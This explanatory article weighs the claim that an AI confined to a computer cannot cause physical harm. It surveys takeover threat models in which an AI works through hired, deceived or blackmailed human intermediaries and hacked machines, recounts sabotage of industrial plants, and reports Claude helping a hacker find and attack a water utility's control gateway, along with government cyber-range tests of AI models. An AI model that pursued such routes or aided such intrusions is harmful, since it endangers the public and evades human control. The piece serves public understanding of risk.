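# Can software cause serious physical harm through digital channels alone? The objection that AI is confined to a computer, and the comparison with technological conquest

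## What does it mean to say that an AI is confined to a computer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and some people who build and study them believe that a sufficiently capable one could kill most of humanity or take control of it. A common objection is that a program has no body and runs on chips in a data centre, where it can calculate and write but cannot lift, cut, burn or poison anything. The objection is about what an AI could do if it tried, and whether one would ever try to do harm is a separate dispute.

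The objection that AI is confined to a computer is at least ten years old, but it reached a much wider public in the autumn of 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. As Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. News organisations described how this might happen; ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) mentions an unstoppable designed disease and a nuclear war. In *Please Don't Let the AI Read This* (2026), Safahi, who wrote a novel about a murderous machine, says sensible people then kept asking him, "How, exactly, would a computer kill anybody? It has no hands."

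In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on the website Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski argued that the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was severely disabled, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Cegłowski said an AI would start out in the same position, "sitting on a server somewhere" and having to persuade people to do things.

### The objection as an argument

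Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A program acts on the world only by sending data.
2. Data do no physical harm until a machine or a person acts on them.
3. People control those machines, and people can refuse.
4. So serious physical harm takes a body, and a program without one cannot cause it.

Both sides accept the first two premises. Writing as a sceptic, Archer (2026) says in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* that there has to be a "bridge" between software and the physical world, and no believer in AI catastrophe would deny it. The two premises also hold for robots, because a program that runs a robot arm works by sending data to the arm's motors. An AI "with a body" is therefore only an AI whose commands a machine carries out directly.

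The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the third premise, which combines a claim about machines with a claim about people. The first is that only a machine's rightful operators can command it. The second is that a person whom an AI asks to do harm will recognize that the request is harmful and refuse. The premise is also worded as "can refuse", while the conclusion requires "will refuse".

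### Channels, actuators and intermediaries

A *digital channel* is any route by which a program affects something outside itself by sending data, such as a command to a machine, a message to a person, a payment, or an order for goods. A program with only an email account and a bank account can send messages and make payments, and by combining the two it can order goods.

Suppose an AI program has to get a steel bracket fixed to a wall in a distant city. It emails a drawing to a machine shop and pays the invoice. The shop loads the drawing into a computer-controlled milling machine, whose motors cut the steel. Those motors are *actuators*, devices that turn a signal into physical movement or energy. Valves, circuit breakers and robot arms are also actuators. A courier then drives the bracket across the country and a handyman screws it to the wall. The courier and the handyman are *human intermediaries*,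 people who carry out a physical act for a remote party. The program paid them in this example, but it might instead have persuaded, threatened or deceived them.

None of this requires meeting anyone in person. *Memetic Judo #2*, a list of ways a program without a body might act, points out that most purchases can be made online, often without physical presence. It includes remote workers and outsourcing firms among the people who could work for an AI without knowing it. The bank account could start empty, since a program could earn money by writing, programming or answering customers' questions. An email can also carry a file that gives its sender control of the recipient's computer, so a program with only these few tools might gain the ability to send commands to the shop's machines.

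People who raise the objection can accept that the bracket would go up, since everyone involved has a reason to agree and no reason to be suspicious. They claim that a seriously harmful job would be different, because the owners would have secured the machines it would require and the people asked to help would balk.

### How much harm counts as serious

Stolen money and ruined reputations are real injuries, but the objection is about physical ones. *Serious physical harm* here means death or lasting injury, or the loss of equipment and services that people need in order to live safely. It comes in very different sizes:

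| Scale | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| One person | A death or a lasting injury |
| One facility | A factory, hospital or power station wrecked or out of action |
| A region | A province without power or water for weeks, or an epidemic in one city |
| A whole society | A country, or many, no longer able to feed, protect or govern its people |

The severity of a harm depends on its duration as well as its extent. A three-hour blackout across a province is mild, but the same blackout lasting three months in winter would kill people. The top of the scale also needs finer divisions. Archer complains that people talk about mass death, the end of modern civilisation and human extinction as if they were the same event, and gives the example of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. One study estimated that such a war could eventually kill more than five billion people,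 mostly through famine, but there would still be survivors. A *takeover*, in which AI systems hold power that people can no longer take back, also belongs at the top of the scale, although it need not kill everyone.

### Three versions of the objection

A person who says that an AI "has no hands" may mean any of three things, and evidence that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

According to the **strong version** of the objection, software without a body can cause no serious physical harm at all. One clear case in which data sent from elsewhere killed a person or wrecked an industrial plant would refute this. The case would count even if a human hacker had sent the data, because the hacker's only physical act would have been typing. Such a case would be an *existence proof*, which shows that something can happen but not how often it does.

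The **moderate version** of the objection accepts that software can cause serious physical harm through digital channels alone, but holds that the harm stays local and people can repair it. Another wrecked factory would not refute this view. A critic would need to show harm across a region or a society that people could not repair in time. Without a recorded case, the critic would need good evidence of a route by which harm could spread that far, which is easier to dispute than harm that has already happened.

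On the **dependence version**, an AI cannot defeat humanity because it needs people to keep its power, chips and networks running. A workable way for an AI to keep its hardware going without people's free cooperation would count against this version, whether it used robots or workers who had no choice or did not know whom they were serving. Examples of hacked factories do not count against it, however many there are. The dependence version gives a reason why an AI could not win and survive, but it does not rule out enormous damage by an AI that was indifferent to its own survival.

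In conversation, people usually raise the versions of this objection together. *Memetic Judo #2* opens with an example in which an imagined sceptic first says that an AI without a robot body has very limited options, then that it would probably not decide to turn against people while it depended on them for servers and electricity. The sceptic has moved from what an AI could do to what it would choose to do.

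Ruling out a robot army does not settle any of the three versions of the claim that an AI is confined to a computer. In *Domination*, Butterick quotes a US congressman who granted that AI could do serious harm but did not count a conquering "army of evil robots" among the dangers. Butterick agrees that the robot army is outlandish, but because an AI would have simpler and cheaper methods. Butterick calls the assumption that it would need mechanical soldiers the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer in the *Terminator* films.

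### Keeping it offline and switching it off

The objection that an AI has no body concerns a program that can still act through digital channels. Some people make a separate claim, that developers can keep a dangerous AI off networks altogether. If that worked completely, the program would have no digital channels through which to cause harm. Developers now freely give AI programs these channels. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) describes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as able to do anything a person could do on a computer.

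Others hold that people can always switch the machine off, which Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), calls perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. This objection concerns how long an AI could keep acting, and an AI might do a lot before anyone switched it off. Popular versions mix this objection with the one that an AI has no body. Safahi's questioners go straight from the missing hands to pulling the plug, and *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) puts newcomers' remarks about computers' lack of arms and legs under a heading about turning the computer off.

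### Lee's case for the sceptics

The fullest statement of the sceptical case is *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a 2023 essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee concedes that computers will eventually think at a human level, and perhaps beyond it, and he finds it "entirely plausible" that AI systems will speed up their own development. But he doubts that their intelligence would give them power.

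Lee argues that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them. Having an idea for a superweapon is not enough to build one, as the career of the physicist Leo Szilard illustrates. Microscopic machines that build things atom by atom, which feature in many takeover stories, may not be possible. If they are, the first ones would probably take large laboratories, a lot of capital and many skilled staff, which an AI would struggle to bring together in secret. Persuasion would not make up for the missing resources, because the AI would need co-conspirators who kept quiet for months or years, and people trust old friends and people they meet in person.

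Lee also thinks that human power depends less on intelligence than people suppose. Humans gained control over nature through large societies of specialists, each with their own tools. A modern weapons expert sent back 100,000 years would starve or be killed by Neanderthals before finishing a gun. An AI would still need human workers to run its data centres. Robots able to replace those workers hardly existed in 2023, so Lee expected any takeover to last decades and leave plenty of time to change course. He was also reassured when he asked a cybersecurity expert for the most important recent attacks on physical facilities and got three from the previous 15 years. He judged that attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging would still be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat".

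Lee defends the moderate version, backed by the dependence version. He does not hold the strong version, and says that a hacker who got into the computers of a factory, a power plant or a military drone could do physical damage. He concludes that people should keep firm control of the physical world, a policy he calls "physicalism." In practice, that means isolating the machinery rather than the AI, by running the computers in power plants and pipelines on physically separate networks. It also means being careful about how many drones, self-driving cars and humanoid robots to put into service.

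*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the newsletter's later review of a book by two of Lee's opponents, adds that a rogue AI would face governments and large companies at a "massive material disadvantage". It also argues that even a brilliant planner has to run slow experiments to find out what works, and that the people under attack could ask other AI systems for advice.

### The standard reply

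The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known early version of this reply in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of that part of the book, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Three of these correspond closely to digital channels. An AI could manipulate people, hack machines, and earn money to hire people and rent machines. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do, so his argument assumes a very powerful AI from the start. He offers concrete scenarios only as illustrations, because he thinks nobody can know the details in advance.

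Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book that Lee's newsletter reviewed. In their online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that an AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or simply ask for their help. With internet access, it could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. It could take over robots by hacking them or deceiving their owners, unless companies had already put it in charge of them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. *Memetic Judo #2* credits Karl von Wendt with the related argument that if an AI needed a body to change the world, a dictator would have to invade countries single-handed.

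These comparisons assume much less capability than Bostrom's superpowers. *Memetic Judo #2* assumes an AI with the skills of human experts, machine speed and the ability to copy itself, and deliberately leaves out superintelligence. If the comparison with a remote worker holds, it refutes the strong version of the objection. It is weaker against the other versions, since remote workers do not ordinarily cause regional blackouts, and a crime boss in prison may be able to order a killing but depends on the guards for food. To support the larger claims, some writers add the historical argument that small forces with a few advantages have overthrown far larger societies. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* cites the Spanish defeat of the Aztecs.

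Lee and his opponents differ most concretely over how much human help an AI would need. Lee pictures a sizeable conspiracy whose members stay loyal for years to something they have never met. Yudkowsky and Soares think a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

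## Has software alone already wrecked machinery or killed people?

The strong version of the objection covers all software, so anyone can check it against about forty years of accident reports and hacking cases. AI plays almost no part in them. They involve ordinary programs, written by people, that sent harmful data to a machine by mistake or on purpose.

### Accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, and a small computer set up the machine for the type of beam the operator typed in. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, when hospitals and clinics had only eleven of the machines.

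In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She had done this work many times, so she quickly moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. The computer needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a correction made within that time. One part of the program then kept the settings for X-rays while another part moved equipment in the beam's path into position for electrons. The program didn't check that the two matched.

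The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. It often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam came on again. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads. Leveson and Turner report that, based on later simulations, he may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, roughly 90 to 140 times as much. He lost the use of both legs, his left arm and his voice, and died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within the month.

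A third patient, in Yakima, Washington, died in April 1987 from complications of an overdose that January, according to an extract from Leveson's later book in the University of Washington's *Software Can Kill*. A different programming fault caused that overdose. *Therac-25*, on the teaching website Computing Cases, says it is impossible to determine which software errors, if any, caused three of the other accidents.

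An older AECL model, the Therac-20, also contained the Tyler error but hurt nobody. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began practising on it. Separate electrical circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on. AECL had left many such protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company assumed that testing had already dealt with programming errors, and it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion.

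Far more people died in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces both crashes to a chain of errors by the manufacturer and its regulator, centred on a flight-control program called MCAS. MCAS could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots, and it relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air. That sensor was faulty on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, and did so again more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it. The plane crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the same sequence brought down Ethiopian Airlines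 flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

The Lion Air plane had behaved the same way on its previous flight, with a different crew. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat recognized what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut the electricity to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had used the switches, so the next crew did not know.

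These accidents count against the premise that people control machines and can refuse a program's commands. The pilots of flight 610 repeatedly resisted the software, but to stop it they needed to know which switch to use, and they had only minutes to work that out. A defender of the strong version can fairly answer that a radiation machine and an airliner are themselves physical bodies, that their makers had put a program in charge of them, and that nobody sent the fatal data from somewhere else.

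### Sabotage from a distance

Hackers have sent such data remotely to *operational technology* (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Cary and Cebul (2020) explain in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that an attacker usually breaks into the office network first and then moves into the OT. To destroy something, the attacker must make the equipment misbehave and also keep the operators from stopping it, for instance by blanking their screens or showing them false readings.

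| Attack | What broke or stopped | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran (discovered 2010) | Centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant | Iran had to replace the machines |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Electricity for about 200,000 people | A few hours |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Electricity in Kyiv | Hours at most |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | An oil and gas plant shut down, undamaged | Short |
| Khuzestan Steel, Iran, 2022 | Equipment for refining molten steel | Unclear |
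| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Controllers at over 30 wind and solar sites; a turbine at a heat plant | Short outage at the heat plant |
| Israeli food producer, 2026 | Three refrigeration compressors | Most of a week |

None of these attacks appears to have injured anyone.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that most observers attribute to the American or Israeli government. It altered the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, and the machines failed for no apparent reason. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them. Stuxnet is imperfect evidence that software can cause such damage through digital channels alone, because Natanz had no connection to the internet and somebody probably carried the worm in on a memory stick, knowingly or not.

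The Israeli case does not have this flaw. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* describes how refrigeration engineers went to a food factory in May because the cold rooms were warming up, and found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and changed the log-in details to lock them out. The intruder had got in through remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update. On the older of the factory's two refrigeration systems, the intruder had changed only settings and safety limits, and the engineers had it running again the same night. On the newer one, the intruder had also wiped the controller's configuration and forced valves into a position that wrecked three compressors and released the refrigerant gas into the air. The engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel to rebuild the configuration. Profero, the security firm that investigated, blamed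 a group directed by the Iranian state.

The intruder did all the damage with ordinary commands, without running a malicious program on the controllers. The attack required no physical equipment beyond what the factory already had. The harm was limited to one facility rather than a whole society, but it shows that software can do serious physical harm without a body of its own.

The evidence from Khuzestan Steel is more dramatic but less complete. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow attacked three Iranian steel companies in June 2022. Version 2's *The Iran Steel Industry Cyber Attack Explained* (2022) analyses footage from a hacked camera inside the Khuzestan plant, which shows a loss of control and then, within 12 minutes, a catastrophic failure. The failure appears to have begun where the plant draws gas out of molten steel under a vacuum. The company's chief executive said at the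 time that it had thwarted the attack and avoided structural damage to its production lines, which is hard to reconcile with the footage.

The attackers in Ukraine cut off the power but, as far as anyone has shown, did not break much of the grid. Understanding AI notes that in 2015 utility workers restored the supply by bypassing the hacked computers. A year later, hackers from Russian military intelligence returned with a more automated program called CRASHOVERRIDE. Parts of it used information from the earlier attack, and other parts found equipment on the network by guessing its names. The hackers also tried to use it to disable the features that protect the grid from damage, but this failed. Power returned to Kyiv within hours.

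The Triton attack could have hurt people if the hackers had not made a programming mistake. Dangerous plants have a safety system, separate from the ordinary controls, that shuts equipment down when pressure or temperature reaches an unsafe level. In 2017 the hackers got into the safety system of a Saudi oil and gas plant, but a mistake in their own program tripped it and shut the plant down. Cary and Cebul write that without the mistake, the hackers would have gained access to the safety controllers and could have done physical damage.

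Hackers attacked wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant in Poland on 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, one of the country's national cyber-response teams, compares the attacks to arson. The hackers damaged controllers where the farms connect to the grid, which cut the grid operator's link to the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, which serves almost half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to wipe the plant's data.

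The hackers got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs their route from a wind farm, through a private mobile network belonging to the grid operator, into the plant. After exploring for a week, the hackers halted the controllers and set a password on them. A steam turbine and a water-treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers and restored their programs from backups while the hackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

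### Deaths from ransomware

A cyberattack can kill without breaking any machinery. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's files until it pays, and in a hospital those files include test results, drug charts and scans. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), the health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay matched a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals with the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Attacked hospitals treated 17 to 25 per cent fewer patients in the first week. Among Medicare patients already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

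The estimate covers patients who were already in the hospital before anyone knew of the attack, so knowledge of the attack did not affect who was admitted. A hospital under attack often turns ambulances away, so the people it admits during the attack may be healthier or sicker than usual, and their death rate would be hard to interpret. Because the estimate is statistical, it cannot show which patients would have lived without the attack. It also leaves out younger people and patients whom ambulances took elsewhere.

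Individual deaths are harder to attribute to an attack. In September 2020 ransomware closed the emergency department of Düsseldorf's university hospital, and an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to Wuppertal instead, which delayed her treatment by about an hour. She died, and many newspapers called her the first person killed by ransomware. German prosecutors investigated the case as a possible negligent homicide and concluded that she was so ill that the delay had made no difference.

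The clearest official finding so far that a cyberattack contributed to a death comes from London. In June 2024 criminals attacked the computer systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several of the city's hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that one of its patients had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. This finding is weaker than a claim that the attack killed the patient, but one would expect a death to have several causes when a hospital loses its laboratory.

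### Why destructive attacks are rare

Few attackers have wrecked industrial equipment, which is surprising given how much of it is online. In Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the food factory is one of about forty entries in a roundup of attacks on industrial organizations for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful of those attacks reached machinery. The article also reports that the company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses over three months of 2025, while the attempts to change anything came from a single machine.

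Help Net Security's explanation is *domain knowledge*, an understanding of the physical process behind a controller. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years. Whoever attacked the food factory also knew which valve positions would send liquid refrigerant back into a compressor, and that this would destroy it. Few hackers know any refrigeration engineering. Cary and Cebul make the same point about pipelines. To burst one, an attacker has to know how much pressure it can take, which pumps feed that section, how to send them commands, and which safety features could prevent the burst. Attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target's systems before acting.

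ZionSiphon is an example of malware written without that knowledge. It was built to attack Israeli water-treatment and desalination plants by raising chlorine levels and pressure. The security company Darktrace found that an error in the program's check for the right target makes it delete itself every time. The function meant to cause the harm only adds text to a settings file, though the part that spreads the program on USB sticks works. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* also concludes that the malware cannot activate and contains no working code for industrial controllers. The malware's authors could write a virus and understood in outline which settings would disrupt a water plant, but they did not know how to make the program change them.

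A far more expert sabotage program, called fast16, came to light only in 2026, though its main components date from 2005. It infected engineers' computers and slightly falsified the results of simulations without any visible sign of error, but it never touched machinery. Part of it became active only when the simulated material reached densities found in the core of a nuclear weapon as it implodes, so its developers must have understood weapon design well enough to know which calculations to falsify. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) infers that they actually used it, because they kept adding support for new versions of the simulation software. By comparison, Kaspersky's researchers call many of today's attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

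The late discovery of fast16 is also a reason to suspect that the count is too low. The engineers at the Israeli factory expected a mechanical fault. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant assumed that maintenance contractors had made a mistake, and CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks that day. Some successful sabotage may still be recorded as ordinary breakdown. Very destructive attacks are less likely to go unnoticed, so the undercount is probably worse for small failures than for large ones.

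### What limits the damage

A safeguard that works independently of the computer may still stop an attacker who understands the equipment. Examples include the circuits in the Therac-20 and a spring-loaded relief valve on a pipeline, which opens when the pressure is too high. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 attack on a Swedish thermal power plant that, according to the country's civil defence minister, failed because of the plant's built-in protection. Such safeguards are usually there to prevent explosions and deaths, and they can leave expensive equipment exposed. At the food factory, the relief valves released the gas, but the compressors were still destroyed.

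Replacing mechanical safeguards with software removes this protection, as happened with AECL's Therac-25. The Triton attackers targeted a safety system that they could reach over a network. A company can save money by running its safety functions on networked computers, and it may not notice the lost protection for years.

People can also take over from the computers. When ransomware hit the water plant of Minot, North Dakota, in March 2026, operators ran it by hand for about 16 hours until they had a replacement server, and the city said the water stayed safe. Ukraine's utility workers also switched to manual operation in 2015. This works only if there are enough staff who still know how to run the plant by hand, and if the process is slow enough for them to respond. Operators of a water plant have hours, while the pilots of flight 302 had six minutes.

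Differences between sites limit how far an attack can spread. Two factories that make the same product may have different layouts, machines and local rules, so an attack written for one will not work unaltered at the other. The safety device in the Triton case was in use at about 18,000 other places, but Cary and Cebul see a natural barrier to repeating an attack because they say the hackers would have had to modify their program for each new target.

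In the autumn of 2026 hackers got around that barrier in Europe's supermarkets. In October they broke into internet-connected refrigeration controls across France, and the Paris prosecutor's office counted about 700 victims. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks later temperatures rose in more than 50 shops in Belgium, more than a dozen others in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and a few in Sweden. *European supermarkets rush to patch vulnerabilities after region-wide fridge hack* (AsiaOne, 2026) counts eight countries where shops had to throw away huge amounts of food. France's cybersecurity agency said the October attackers had got into controllers of several brands.

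The supermarket attacks could reach many stores because they were simple. Warming a freezer takes no special knowledge of the site and does much the same damage anywhere. The attack on the Israeli food factory involved the same general kind of equipment, but the intruder went deep into one installation and broke it. In the recorded cases, attackers have more or less had to choose between crude attacks on many sites and ruinous damage at one. The Polish attackers came closest to combining the two, damaging controllers at more than 30 sites in one morning. They knew how to disable the equipment, but they apparently didn't know how to use it to stop the wind farms generating, or they chose not to.

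Connections between sites may weaken the barrier further. The grid operator's private network let any device on it contact any other, which is how the hackers got from a wind farm into a heating plant. CERT Polska asked other Polish users of such networks and found that this setup was common, and it believes the same is true abroad.

### Is it only a nuisance?

Lee judged that attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging would still be a nuisance, based on three cases: Stuxnet, the 2015 Ukrainian blackout and the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol from Texas to the south-eastern United States. The criminals hit the pipeline's billing computers, the pipeline stopped for a few days, and some states briefly ran short of fuel.

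Three attacks in 15 years is one every five years, so a hundred times as many would be 20 a year. If each were ten times as bad as the Ukrainian blackout, it would cut power to 2 million people for a few hours or to 200,000 for a day or two. Twenty such blackouts a year, spread around the world, would cause a lot of trouble but would not bring down a civilization. Lee's conclusion is therefore right for the examples he gives.

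Lee left out hospitals. If the American estimate of 42 to 67 deaths is about right, attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as deadly would kill 42,000 to 67,000 people in six years among Medicare patients alone. This calculation is crude, since attacks cannot multiply indefinitely within a fixed number of hospitals. But few people would call that many deaths a nuisance, even though they are nowhere near the existential threat Lee contrasted it with.

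Multiplying also treats attacks as separate events, each with its own repair crew. In most of the recorded cases, the harm stayed small because someone fixed things quickly, with spare parts, saved programs and outside specialists. Even with all of these, the Israeli factory needed most of a week, partly because the new compressors did not match the old ones and the engineers had to rework the whole system. If 500 factories needed the same few specialists and the same compressors in the same week, the last in line would wait far longer. Twenty blackouts in one country on a single January night would be much more dangerous than twenty spread over a year. No one has yet managed simultaneous attacks on that scale, so we can't judge from the record how well repair crews would cope.

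Lee read the mild record so far as a sign that hacking has limited physical effects. Help Net Security agrees that most attempts on industrial systems have ended as nuisances, but attributes this to attackers not knowing enough about the machines. Both explanations can be partly true. Relief valves and hand-operated breakers will keep working however clever attackers become. Attackers' ignorance is a much less dependable protection, because they can learn or ask someone who knows. Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI tools to close much of the gap between today's crude attackers and the creators of Stuxnet, and an AI model has already identified the gateway to the industrial equipment for a hacker attacking the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico.

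## How well can AI systems attack industrial machinery?

Most attackers have not known enough about industrial machinery to wreck it, so the threat from AI depends largely on whether it can supply that knowledge. The evidence comes from one real break-in and several experiments, nearly all from 2026.

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified hacker broke into several Mexican government organizations and stole large amounts of data. The hacker did much of the technical work with commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The security company Gambit recovered the hacker's files, and Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed more than 350 of them.

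According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the hacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. The hacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and had told Claude nothing about it. While listing the machines on the network, Claude found a server running vNode, a product that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers and lets staff control the equipment through a web page. Claude identified what the server was for, rated it an important target, and found that only one password protected it. It then consulted the manufacturer's documentation and listed likely passwords, some factory defaults and others specific to the utility. A program tried them in bulk, but none worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the hacker got any closer to the pumps.

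Accounts differ slightly on how much of this Claude did unprompted. Dragos says Claude analysed the server independently and picked out the login page as a promising way in. Help Net Security says the hacker was looking for data to steal until Claude's discovery, and then told Claude to attack. Both can be true if Claude found and assessed the target by itself and the hacker then ordered the attack.

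Claude gave the hacker real help by recognizing an industrial gateway that the hacker apparently didn't know was there and explaining its importance. But this took knowledge of a software product, whereas the attack on the Israeli food factory took refrigeration engineering. At Monterrey, a decent password stopped Claude before it needed to know anything about pumps or chlorine. Help Net Security therefore goes too far when it concludes that a model with this ability supplies exactly the expertise whose absence has kept these attacks rare.

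Dragos is more cautious. It says current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, and that it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own. It thinks AI mainly made the attack faster. Claude found the gateway within hours, while mapping a network by hand usually takes considerably longer. Claude also wrote the hacker's main tool, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules built on publicly known techniques, and kept revising it as parts failed. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a bulletin from the American water industry's security network, warns utilities that they now have less time between a break-in to their office network and possible trouble at the plant, and that more people can now attempt such an attack.

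### Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

Dragos was describing the models of early 2026, and AI models improved quickly after that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attack and defence. It had two ranges in the spring. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's office network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on the control software of a power plant.

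In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck among that range's ordinary office computers, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warns that the failure does not show the model was bad at attacking industrial controls. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model, tested in May, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6.

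A 30 per cent success rate might put off a human saboteur, who risks arrest with every attempt, but it is less of a deterrent when anyone can run many copies of a program against many plants. Each failure may still alert somebody. Both ranges were also easy targets, because the simulated networks were small, the model started with access to them, no one was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

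AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helping to review the design. Despite its name, the range simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power plant. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weak route for models to find. The models had to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the administrator of the company's research computers.

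AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, though one run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

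*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Automatic security software was running on the network, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. AISI had also disabled one of Windows' protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

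Because of the router mistake, the network the models beat was not quite the one AISI thought it had built. But real companies make such mistakes too, and few have a national security agency review their designs. A bigger reservation is that the test had no defenders. In September the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate hacking skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 100 per cent for simulated network attacks but only 52 per cent for evasion, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that is much better at breaking in but no better at hiding could do very well on Zero Energy and still be stopped by an alert security team, which would have had most of a day to notice it.

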